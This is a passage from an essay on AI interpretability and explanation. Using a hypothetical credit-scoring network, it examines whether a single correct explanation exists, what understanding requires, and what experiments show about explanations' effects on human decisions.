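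Two non-overlapping subsets also may not amount to two explanations. The neurons' effects were mostly additive, so the 12 neurons may be like weights on one side of a scale, any few of which can tip it. In that case, "the model got to Scar by way of Simba" could still be the only correct account of the steps, although no one set of neurons would be the only correct account of where those steps happen.

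*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this kind of redundancy overdetermination, which means that a network contains several mechanisms that are each sufficient for the behaviour. The paper distinguishes it from underspecification, in which there is too little data to decide between explanations. Someone who thinks there is one correct explanation can accept overdetermination by saying that this explanation lists all the mechanisms. This answer fits Yavuz's results fairly well, but it is less adequate for the XOR network, where researchers could also interpret the same circuit in hundreds of ways.

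Yavuz's other experiment shows how easily a misleading explanation can pass the usual test. A fourth model, Qwen3-0.6B, chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons changed almost nothing. This result doesn't establish that the 12 neurons contain the model's knowledge of capitals. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from questions about other countries, the answers hardly changed. The neurons had nearly the same activations whatever the country, so they can't explain why the model chose Paris over Stockholm.

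### How much depends on the analyst

Researchers who search for a circuit make many choices, such as how to disable a component and how to score the result. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether these choices affect what the researchers would tell a regulator. If two competent analysts examine the same model and file contradictory explanations, a regulator has little reason to rely on either.

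Mahale examined how GPT-2 small, an early and much-studied language model, completes a sentence with the right name. The study combined six methods of finding circuits with different ways of disabling components, measures of success, thresholds, prompts and random samples, for a total of 15,840 settings. All the options came from published implementations. Mahale then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement about which layers the behaviour mainly depends on (early, middle or late) and how spread out the circuit is.

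Let $N$ be the number of settings that yielded a statement and $n_c$ the number that yielded statement $c$. The probability that two settings chosen at random yield different statements is

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}.$$

If six out of ten analysts said "early layers" and four said "late layers", $F$ would be $1 - (30 + 12)/90$, or about 53%. Mahale found an $F$ of 73.2%. The two most common statements contradict each other about where in the model the behaviour comes from. One, with 41.1% of the total, attributed it to early layers and a spread-out circuit, and the other, with 28.5%, attributed it to late layers and a sparse circuit.

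The 73.2% figure exaggerates the problem, though, because some circuits had 10 of the model's 32,491 connections and others had 10,000. Two analysts whose circuits differ that much in size may well name different main layers without disagreeing about much else. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, and only the layers the statements named, 27.1% of pairs still differed, which would be an uncomfortable rate of disagreement between two auditors.

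The smallest circuits also completed only about half of the sentences correctly, roughly the same as guessing between the two names. Some of the disagreement is therefore between poor explanations. In 8,279 of the 15,840 settings, no circuit met the threshold, so those settings yielded no statement. This happened far more often with some measures of success than with others. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Mahale had planned a replication on a second model but had not yet run it.

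*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that circuits with different structures can carry out the same computation, in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. If this is generally true, a model could have one correct algorithm even though it has no single correct circuit. Mahale tested whether this could explain the disagreement between circuits by comparing which sentences each circuit completed correctly. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of the sentences, almost exactly the rate expected by chance given how often each was right. Circuits that carry out the same computation should succeed and fail on the same sentences, so a shared computation does not seem to explain the disagreement.

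### Categories that researchers bring with them

Méloux and colleagues found logic gates in their networks, but they had searched only for logic gates. The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith describes a related mistake, the inscription error, in which someone imposes categories on a system and then reads them back off it "as if that constituted an independent empirical discovery or theoretical result". Pafla and colleagues see a risk of this error in circuit tracing, a method developed at the AI company Anthropic.

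*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers train a second network, the replacement model, to imitate what the original model's neurons compute. They call its units features. Only a small share are active at any time, and many respond to something a person can name. For a given prompt, the researchers draw a graph of how the active features affect one another and the output, then remove the parts that contribute least.

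The remaining graph may still contain hundreds of features and tens of thousands of connections, so the researchers label features by looking at the passages in which they are active, and group related features by hand into "supernodes".

The Dallas and Austin example comes from a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used circuit tracing to find out whether Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, first works out that Dallas is in Texas or has memorised the answer.

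Their graph contained a group of features for Dallas, which activated a group for Texas. A group for the word "capital" activated another that they labelled "say a capital". This group and the Texas group both activated "say Austin", which made the model write the answer. The graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin. The researchers concluded that the model really reasons in two steps here and also uses a shortcut.

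The labels in this account leave out a lot. One Texas feature responds to passages about Texas law and government, but the researchers ignored that aspect because it had little to do with the question. In another example, Ameisen and colleagues grouped three features that respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, because only the word's first letter mattered for the prompt. They write that the right grouping depends on the claim they are making about the mechanism. They tried to automate the grouping, but no automatic method produced all the groups they needed.

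The features also depend on the researchers' choices. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with the word "during" but found no feature that was active in all of them. Each feature covered only some of the prompts, and features became more specific as the replacement model got larger. Whether the model appears to have a single concept of saying "during" therefore depends partly on the size of the replacement model.

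Pafla and colleagues call this hand-grouping "ontological scaffolding", because people supply the concepts that make the graph intelligible. Lindsey and colleagues are open about this. They describe their diagrams as "subjectively determined simplifications", and report that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. (Pafla and colleagues give the figure as about 35%.)

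### What the replies save

Every science sorts things into categories. A biologist who describes an animal by its organs ignores nearly everything about its molecules, but the organs are still real. Pafla and colleagues note that Smith himself thinks some sorting in advance is always necessary. The important question is whether the categories could have turned out to be wrong.

In the Dallas example, the predictions could have failed, because Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects of their interventions. When they suppressed the Dallas group, the Texas group became less active but "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" group, "say a capital" became less active but the Texas group hardly changed. The swap that produced "Sacramento" also matched their prediction. It would be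 odd for all these predictions to come true if "Texas" were only a label in the researchers' minds.

Some of the group's findings also contradicted its expectations. When the model wrote a second line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before it began that line. The researchers had expected it to improvise until it needed a rhyming word. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line that ended in "habit". If researchers were only reading their own assumptions into the model, they should not get surprises like this one.

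These tests support the claim that an explanation in human terms can be right or wrong about a model's internals, but they don't show that only one explanation is correct, since a different way of grouping the same features might also have passed.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that there is one correct explanation, the ur-explanation. They use the "no miracles" argument that an explanation is probably close to the ur-explanation if it predicts a network's activations at every layer. They name one explanation that they think succeeds, which describes how a small network does arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock. They acknowledge that other explanations do less well.

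But the claim that ur-explanations are unique appears only in the argument's conclusion, with no separate step to support it. The argument also depends on false explanations rarely passing a test, which would make passing good evidence of truth. In the XOR network, two algorithms passed a demanding test perfectly, and at most one of them could be the only correct one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi could answer that their test is harder, because an explanation has to match the activations at every layer, while the circuits that Méloux and colleagues found leave some neurons out. This is a fair point, and the harder test would probably shorten the list of candidates. However, a copy of the whole network would pass it as well as anything could, and that would not help Lucie. Their argument makes it plausible that a network has real structure for explanations to get right, but it doesn't show that only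 one useful description of that structure is correct.

Mahale's comparison with random circuits supports the more modest conclusion. Mahale drew random sets of connections and turned them into statements by the same rule. With size held fixed, 42.3% of pairs of random circuits yielded different statements, compared with 27.5% of pairs of circuits that the methods had found. So the methods' results depend on something in the model and not only on the analyst's settings.

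Doing better than chance is a weak test, however. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found apparent brain activity related to emotion. The paper reviews evidence that many popular interpretability methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends running the same method on a randomised copy of the network and comparing the results. Mahale randomised the circuits but not the network, so Mahale's comparison can't rule out that the method would also produce plausible explanations for a random network.

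Williams and colleagues never expected a single correct way to divide up a network. A nerve cell's firing can be described as a single event or, at a lower level, as channels opening and closing in the cell's membrane, and both descriptions are true. On this view, it is not a problem that a small replacement model yields one feature where a large one yields several more specific ones.

This still gives people much of what they want from looking inside a model, because an explanation can be accurate without being the only accurate one. But explanations at different levels have different weaknesses. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares circuits made of large components with circuits made of single neurons. The large components were mostly the same across examples of a task, but also across unrelated tasks, so they revealed little about any particular task. The neurons differed between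 tasks, but they also varied between examples of the same task.

Differences of level don't account for every conflict either. Méloux and colleagues found conflicts while holding the level and the purpose fixed, and Mahale's statements about early and late layers are also at the same level. Conflicts of this kind may be harmless for some purposes. Méloux and colleagues point out that physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that refer to different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can likewise use conflicting explanations, but an auditor who has to certify that a particular mechanism is present cannot.

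The accuracy premise therefore has to be weaker. An explanation can be accurate at a stated level of description and by a stated test, and more than one explanation may do equally well. If the bank told Lucie that her late payments had lowered her score, it could still be right or wrong. But it couldn't defend its answer as a copy of the single correct explanation inside SmartCredit.

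## Why accurate information may not produce understanding

Whichever accurate account of Lucie's score the bank gives her, it has to decide how much detail to include. The full record of the computation was no use to her. A few lines about late payments and income would be easier to follow but would leave out nearly all of what SmartCredit did.

A short account of the network may also have to be false. If it matched the network on every applicant, the bank could use it to score people and stop using the network. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, quoted by the philosopher Andrés Páez in *Axe the X in XAI*, concludes from this that explanations of such networks "must be wrong".

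But an explanation can leave information out without being false. "Your late payments lowered your score" can be true even though it omits the rest of Lucie's file. A short account becomes false when it describes a simpler process and presents it as SmartCredit's own, such as a formula that subtracts 20 points per late payment when the network's penalty actually varies with everything else in the file. Some of the most popular methods produce formulas of this kind, so they do face a choice between explanations that are complete but incomprehensible and ones that are comprehensible but partly false.

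### What understanding adds to information

A true answer can leave someone without understanding even if they remember it perfectly. Páez retells an example from the philosopher Henk de Regt, in which a student says that global warming happens because of rising CO2. She is right, but unless she has some model of the climate that connects the gas to the warming, she only knows what the cause is and couldn't work out, for instance, what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped.

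Philosophers of science disagree about what this student lacks. Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, discusses two philosophers who tie understanding closely to explanation. Michael Strevens holds that scientific understanding essentially involves explanation, and Kareem Khalifa holds that a theory of how people know explanations captures everything important about understanding. Both could say that the student knows too little of the explanation. De Regt considers understanding a skill that people show by using what they know, for example to build a simplified model of something complicated. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski say it is the ability to infer correctly what would happen if things were different. By that standard, Lucie might know that late payments lowered her score and still not understand the score, because she doesn't know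 whether a higher income would make up for them.

Daniel Wilkenfeld's account in *Understanding as Compression* fits the bank's failure especially well. He recalls a fellow graduate student who memorised a long proof in logic to save time in an exam. If the student had forgotten one step, he would have been lost. A logician who has never memorised the proof can rebuild it from a few rules and a general idea of how it goes. For Wilkenfeld, understanding is having such a compact starting point and being able to generate the rest from it. On his account, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more information of the useful kind from a shorter, accurate description.

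To measure length, Wilkenfeld borrows the principle of minimum description length from statistics. If $H$ is a hypothesis about the pattern in some data $D$, the best hypothesis is the one that minimises

$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

where $L(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis and $L(D \mid H)$ is the length of the data when one describes them with its help. A sequence of a million digits that alternates between 0 and 1 takes a million symbols to write out, but only a few to describe as "alternate, starting with 0". SmartCredit's 150,000 weights are more like the memorised proof. Lucie would have to store every one, because she knows no rule that would give her some of them from the others.

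Understanding in this sense comes in degrees. When Wilkenfeld tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late because a meeting ran long, she partly understands why. His spouse, who has sat through such meetings, understands more because she can work out what sort of thing probably held him up. Similarly, one line about late payments would help Lucie understand her score a little, and would help an experienced loan officer understand it better.

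Wilkenfeld requires the compact description to be accurate, but *Muddy understanding* (Wilkenfeld, 2017) treats accuracy and intelligibility as separate standards for judging how well someone understands. The record of Lucie's computation scores as high as possible on accuracy and very low on intelligibility. The accuracy premise ranks explanations by accuracy alone.

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reports that philosophers generally agree understanding is not just the "aha!" feeling, which the students in Craver's lecture on black holes might well have had. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls successful prediction necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding. A loan officer who has seen thousands of SmartCredit's scores might predict the next one quite well without knowing why it is high or low.

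### A chip with nothing hidden

The 6502 is a microprocessor from the 1970s that ran early home computers and games consoles, and engineers know exactly how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) treated it like a brain to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would reveal what the engineers know. They used a simulation, based on microscope images of the chip, that gave them the state of all 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. Nobody has data like this for a human brain. They chose the start-up of three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's "behaviours".

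In one experiment, researchers disabled a microprocessor's transistors one at a time, by forcing each to stay on, and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. But 186 transistors were necessary for only one game. These transistors aren't specialized for that game, because they belong to general-purpose parts such as circuits for adding numbers. A neuroscientist who found brain cells with the same pattern might still conclude that some of them were specialized for Donkey Kong.

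The other methods found plenty of structure too, much of it real, but little that would help anyone see how the chip computes:

| Method | What it found | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting transistors by their connections | Several "types" of transistor | There is one physical type |
| Relating activity to the picture | Some transistors strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel | The five examples shown have no direct role in setting the brightness |
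| Averaging activity over regions | Rhythms like those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Checking whether one region's past activity helps predict another's | In Pitfall, no influence of the accumulator (which holds results) on the registers (small stores for numbers) | The accumulator does affect the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | Patterns that follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing memory | Both signals exist, but they reveal little about how the chip processes information |

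A student of electrical engineering instead learns that the processor fetches an instruction from memory, for example to add the contents of two registers. It decodes the instruction, switches on the unit that does arithmetic, stores the result and goes on to the next instruction. The arithmetic unit contains adders, which consist of logic gates, which consist of transistors. This account barely mentions individual transistors and is far shorter than the simulation's output of about 1.5 gigabytes per second. The student can also use it to work out what the chip would do with a program nobody has run on it.

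Jonas and Kording's data were complete and accurate but did not produce this understanding, so completeness and accuracy aren't enough. But nobody had given them an explanation, so the result is less damaging to the transfer premise than it might seem. Many students do understand when a teacher gives them the textbook account, which is also accurate. A defender of the information-transfer view therefore still needs a standard for choosing what to include. For the chip, the important information is its division into parts and levels, which the raw data lacked despite being accurate.

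Neural networks may be harder to understand than the 6502 chip in one respect. A small team designed the chip from parts with separate functions, so a short description of it existed before anyone tried to analyze it. Nobody designed SmartCredit's middle layers, and there may be no description of them that short.

In other respects, interpretability researchers are better placed than Jonas and Kording, who suggest that they would have learned more if they had isolated a single computation, or had known that processors contain adders and searched for one. Interpretability researchers can choose a network's inputs to isolate a computation, and Lindsey and colleagues had a specific question about two-step reasoning when they traced the path from Dallas to Austin. Still, the mistake about Donkey Kong transistors is easy to repeat, for example with the 12 neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capitals.

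### Whether a false explanation can still explain

The textbook account of the chip is short and more or less true. Páez argued in 2019 that such accounts are usually unavailable for opaque neural networks. Philosophers have traditionally held that a scientific explanation must be true, which they call the factivity condition. Without this condition, they would have to accept that phlogiston, a substance chemists once believed escaped from burning things, explains fire. Páez argued that meeting the condition requires access to the inner workings of the thing being explained or to the full set of its causes. He thought opaque networks prevent such access because nobody can trace their successes and failures to particular paths through the hidden layers.

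Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher take the opposite view, that an explanation remains an explanation however complicated it gets. SmartCredit's weights and Lucie's data together entail her score of 550, so on this view they explain it, whether or not anyone can understand them. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez objects that laws must be general, whereas a list of weights is only a collection of particular facts. He adds that nobody can verify the weights in the hidden layers, and that many different settings would predict equally well, so nobody can tell which of them produced a given output.

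The last two objections are weak. The bank has SmartCredit's weights on file, so it knows which settings it is using, even if others would have worked as well. Páez's better argument is that the effect of one input in a network depends on the values of the others, so even someone who knows every weight can't easily say what Lucie's late payments contributed. Erasmus and colleagues are right that a true account exists, but it doesn't connect her score to anything she asked about. Interpretability researchers have since begun to supply some of these connections, as in the Dallas example, but only for parts of what a model does.

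In the 2019 paper, Páez concluded that researchers should aim directly at understanding, which may not require strict truth. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the positions of the tunnels. These distortions help travellers understand the network better, provided that the lines, stations and connections are right. Páez borrows the philosopher Catherine Elgin's phrase "true enough" for models that depart from the truth only where it doesn't matter for the purpose at hand. Newton's physics is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that an engineer who uses it to investigate a collapsed bridge can't understand why the bridge fell. Some falsehoods do prevent understanding. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, someone who blames vandals for a house fire caused by faulty wiring does not understand why the house burned down.

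Critics think simplified explanations of networks are more like the story about the vandals than the subway map. Babic and co-authors, whom Fleisher quotes, call such explanations "fool's gold". They complain that the reasons given may not be the actual ones, so people are left with "ersatz understanding". Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection.

His main example is LIME, a feature attribution method. To explain Lucie's refusal, LIME would make many altered copies of her application, ask SmartCredit for a decision on each, and fit a simple weighted sum to the results, giving most importance to the copies closest to the original. The weights in this sum then show how much each feature supposedly mattered. Fleisher reconstructs the objection to methods like this in three premises:

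- The explanation is a model that computes a different function from the original.
- It does not reproduce the original's outputs perfectly.
- An explanation with both of these faults probably does not provide a significant degree of understanding.

Fleisher grants the first two and denies the third, because scientific models often have both faults. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its amount and temperature. It falsely assumes that the molecules never interact, and it is roughly accurate only under certain conditions. Yet pupils understand gases better after learning it. Biologists use even less realistic assumptions to explain why vampire bats feed blood to neighbours that have failed to find any. Their model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions remove complications that would obscure how a bat gains in the long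 run by sharing with others that share.

Such deliberate falsehoods are called idealizations, and Fleisher argues that LIME's have the same benefits. They make the explanation simple enough to follow. They show what is unimportant by setting its influence to zero, as the gas law does with interactions between molecules. They also leave out some real influences so that others stand out. For example, LIME ignores drastic changes to Lucie's file, although these could well affect the decision, and focuses on small changes because she is more likely to be able to make them.

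The analogy is weakest on flagging, because a falsehood is flagged only if people recognise it. Anyone who has studied physics knows that molecules interact, but when Lucie sees a zero next to "French film fans", she can't tell whether SmartCredit did not use that feature or whether it matters little for applicants almost identical to her. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, therefore asks whether the people who receive an explanation understand its limits. She also argues that Fleisher shows only that methods like LIME are meant to produce good idealizations, not that they do.

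Her example of a bad idealization is a 2021 Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the modellers let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres but let nitrogen from farms spread much further, so the model overstated farms' share of the pollution. The ideal gas law's false assumption that molecules don't interact does no comparable harm at low pressure and high temperature, because a more exact equation that includes the interactions gives almost the same result.

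Sullivan derives a similar test for explanations from Strevens's work on idealization. Let $b$ be the network's decision, $X$ the full set of input features, and $I_e$ the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The explanation passes if

$$b(X - Y) = b(X) \quad \text{for every } Y \subset I_e,$$

that is, if removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features leaves the decision unchanged. If French film fans really were irrelevant to Lucie's refusal, SmartCredit should still refuse her without them. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this test. She doubted that LIME and a related method, SHAP, would pass it reliably, since researchers had managed to make both hide the feature that mattered most to a model's decision.

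Fleisher admits that LIME and SHAP can rank different features as the most important for the same decision, and that successful uses of such methods may be rare so far. His argument nevertheless defeats the rationalization objection in its general form, because an explanation can be false in places and still produce understanding. But the bank can't defend a particular explanation of Lucie's score by citing the gas law. It has to check that that explanation's false parts make no difference to what she wants to know.

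### Understanding shown in use

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez proposes to stop arguing about what counts as an explanation and to speak of "understandable AI" instead. Páez welcomes any method that helps people understand. People show their understanding by what they can do, such as predicting what would have happened under other conditions, or repairing a system, improving it, profiting from it or tricking it. An observer can check these abilities without guessing what the person is thinking. How much a person has to be able to do depends on their purposes, so a doctor who uses a model need not be able to do everything that the engineer who built it can.

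Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, sees two threats to the objectivity of explanations: they may depend too heavily on the audience, or they may no longer be required to be true. Páez's proposal is fairly safe from the first, because whether a person's predictions are correct doesn't depend on what that person thinks of them. The second is a bigger problem for the proposal, since someone can apparently use a system well and still be wrong about it.

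For example, someone with Jonas and Kording's list of transistors could disable one and reliably stop one game while the other two still started. They might also believe the transistor was made for that game. That belief would do no harm until they tried to predict how disabling the transistor would affect a fourth game.

Fleisher describes a similar case, in which an image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A user who thought it recognised the animals' features could have predicted its answers correctly as long as the wolves appeared in snow, but a wolf on grass would have revealed the mistake.

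Páez could answer that these people don't use the systems well, because they would fail as soon as conditions changed. But this answer makes truth a requirement again, because a person has to be right about what the output depends on to be right about a wide range of changed conditions. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski accept this and require understanding to be true. Páez disagrees, partly because many claims about what would have happened are impossible to verify. But many such claims about a neural network are easy to verify. The bank only has to change an entry in Lucie's file and run SmartCredit again.

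Success of this kind still doesn't require true beliefs about the network's internals. The overlap method and the one-sided method of computing "exactly one" flag the same applications, so a clerk who believed that SmartCredit used the wrong method could work with the flags for years without making a mistake. The clerk would understand which applications get flagged but not how the network decides. An engineer who wanted to alter one of the steps would need to understand both.

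Successful use also doesn't show that an explanation of SmartCredit's decisions explains why people fail to repay. Oh and Jin (2026) point out in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that researchers test a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Even perfect results on both tests would not show whether the model reaches its predictions in the way that the world produces the outcomes. At most, the bank would have a hypothesis to investigate with other evidence. It could use the scores to lend profitably and still be quite mistaken about what causes defaults.

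## What explanations do to people's decisions

The bank can test explanations of SmartCredit's scores without first deciding what understanding is. According to the use premise, people who understand an output make better decisions, so the bank could give some loan officers the scores with explanations and others only the scores, then compare how well the two groups predict who will repay.

### What a piece of information is worth

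Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose judging explanations entirely by their effect on decisions. They treat an explanation as a signal, something a person observes before choosing, and value it by how much it can improve decisions. This requires describing the decision precisely, by listing the available actions and the possible states of the world and giving a score $u(a,s)$ to each action $a$ in each state $s$. For a loan officer, the actions are to approve or refuse, and the state is whether the applicant would repay.

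They then imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each signal occurs in each state and always takes the action with the highest expected score. After observing a signal $V$, this reasoner scores on average

$$R_V = \mathbb{E}_{v}\left[\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\left[u(a,s)\mid V=v\right]\right].$$

$R_V$ is the best average score anyone can achieve when they see only the signal, and $R_\varnothing$ is the best average score without any signal. The value of information is the difference, $\Delta = R_V - R_\varnothing$.

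One of their examples is a doctor who must decide whether a patient should have a biopsy. Suppose a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing no biopsy always scores 0.5. A test comes back positive for half of all patients:

| Test result | Chance of disease | Expected score with a biopsy | Expected score without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Negative | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

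Without the test result, the doctor knows only that the chance of disease is 0.4, the average of 0.7 and 0.1. A biopsy would score 0.4 on average, so it is better not to do one, which scores 0.5. With the result, the doctor should do a biopsy after a positive test and not after a negative one, which scores $0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ on average. The value of the information is the difference between 0.6 and 0.5, or 0.1.

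Now suppose a program reads the test result, predicts disease, and adds the explanation "the risk is high because the test was positive". An ideal doctor who has seen the result still scores 0.6. Guo and colleagues prove this in general as their Proposition 1. If $X$ is the input, $\hat{Y}$ the model's prediction and $Z$ an explanation computed from the two, then

$$R_{X \cup \hat{Y} \cup Z} = R_{X \cup \hat{Y}}.$$

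This is because $X$ and $\hat{Y}$ together determine $Z$, so $Z$ cannot change the beliefs of someone who already has both and has drawn every conclusion they support. By the same reasoning, the prediction itself is useless to an ideal reasoner who sees everything the model sees, so an ideal loan officer with Lucie's whole file would not need SmartCredit.

The proposition shows that explanations can help only people who do not already extract all the useful information from the input. Real loan officers do not, so explanations could still help them. A doctor who acts on only half of the positive tests and never orders a biopsy after a negative one scores 0.55. An explanation that drew attention to the other positive tests could raise the score to 0.6, but one that made the doctor order a biopsy for everyone would lower it to 0.4, which is worse than having no test.

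The proposition also applies only when the person has the input. A loan officer who sees only the number 550 could learn something new from hearing about Lucie's late payments. It covers only decisions that depend on facts about the world, such as whether Lucie would repay, and assumes an ideal reasoner who already knows how the model's predictions relate to those facts. A developer looking for a fault in SmartCredit does not know this, and may learn about the model from an explanation that would tell an ideal loan officer nothing about Lucie.

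### People who could see the whole model

Most experiments on explanations use approximate ones, so a defender of the information-transfer view can blame a bad result on inaccuracy. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments to which this defence doesn't apply. The model predicted New York apartment prices by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding the results, so anyone who saw the weights had a complete and exact account of how it worked.

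In four experiments with a total of 3,800 participants, the researchers showed some people the model's weights and others only its predictions. The model used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predicted prices, so any difference in decisions had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. If understanding a model means being able to work out what it would do, they understood it better than the others did. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights. Following the model more closely would have made them more accurate, because on ordinary apartments it did better than the participants.

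People who could see the model's weights were also worse at catching a large mistake. The model added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it badly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Everybody who saw its prediction overestimated the price, but in the first two experiments people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's figure than people who could not. This is surprising because the weight on bathrooms was what they needed to see to find the error.

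The later experiments suggest that the weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In the third, participants estimated every price before learning that there was a model, and those who then saw the weights corrected the model's mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared.

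These results are a direct problem for the use premise, because people received an accurate account, understood it by a reasonable test, and still decided no better. They also bear on transfer, because people who saw all eight weights were worse at guessing the model's predictions than the other groups, including those who saw no weights. Eight numbers were apparently too many to use comfortably, though far fewer than SmartCredit's 150,000. However, the participants were members of the public recruited online, and a professional valuer might have coped better.

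### Explanations that make people agree

If an AI is much more accurate than the people it advises, almost anything that makes them follow it will improve their decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noted that this could explain many of the improvements reported in earlier studies. In one study of deceptive hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time.

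Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the entrance test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Participants earned a bonus for each correct answer. In the review tasks, they earned an extra bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they could not do by always following the AI.

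All groups who received the AI's advice did better on average than either people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not measurably improve on showing the AI's prediction and confidence. On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the prediction and confidence, and 88% when LIME also highlighted the words that had most influenced the prediction. To check whether better explanations would help, the researchers also tried highlights chosen by one of their own team, but these did not significantly improve accuracy either.

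The overall averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's preferred answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This makes sense, because such an explanation presents evidence for only one answer. If a review begins with praise and ends with a complaint, someone who sees only the praise highlighted may stop reading before the complaint. Another version highlighted the evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those cases, but their overall accuracy didn't improve, perhaps because doubting an answer is easier than finding the right one.

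The book reviews were an exception, as explanations of the AI's preferred answer made people about 5 percentage points more accurate when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that seeing obvious errors may have taught them to be careful.

Fluent text has much the same effect as highlighted words. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, and some also saw a written explanation, which the researchers had told the model to make neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive.

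None of the explanations clearly changed how often people were right. People who read a neutral explanation followed the prediction more often than people who saw only the prediction, but this increase seems to have been at least as large when the prediction was wrong as when it was right. The extremely persuasive explanations did not produce the most agreement, but people took much longer to decide after reading them. GPT-4o, which is now an old model, wrote the explanations, but newer models wrote similar ones for the same prompts.

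People in such experiments don't always read the explanations they are shown. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), participants predicted which students would drop out of university, saw an AI's suggestion, and could then change their answer. One of the explanations contained a hidden instruction to choose the wrong answer. Of the participants shown that explanation, 87% missed the instruction, although they had all passed an ordinary attention test. In 44.8% of cases, people spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

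The hidden instruction was a hard test because it came with an easy case, where the AI's suggestion matched everyone's first answer. People spent about half as long on their final decision when the suggestion matched, and it is sensible not to study the reasons for something one already believes. They weren't careless about the task as a whole. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% with the AI's advice, though this includes a group who saw no explanations, and those who decided quickly were no less accurate than those who took their time. But when people barely read an explanation, we can't tell whether understanding it would have improved their decisions.

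### What 74 papers add up to

The experiments so far could be unlucky choices, so it helps to look at many together. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments from 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many of the experiments tested several conditions, which gave a total of 370 effect sizes. (Guo and colleagues describe the analysis as covering 370 studies, which is a slip.)

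On average, people with AI help did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. This loss occurred only when the AI was better than the people, and in those cases it was 0.54. When the people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone, by 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

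Whether the AI's output came with an explanation made no significant difference. This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because the analysis mostly compares different studies, with different tasks and participants. Their results also varied widely, so an average effect of nearly zero might combine explanations that help with others that do harm.

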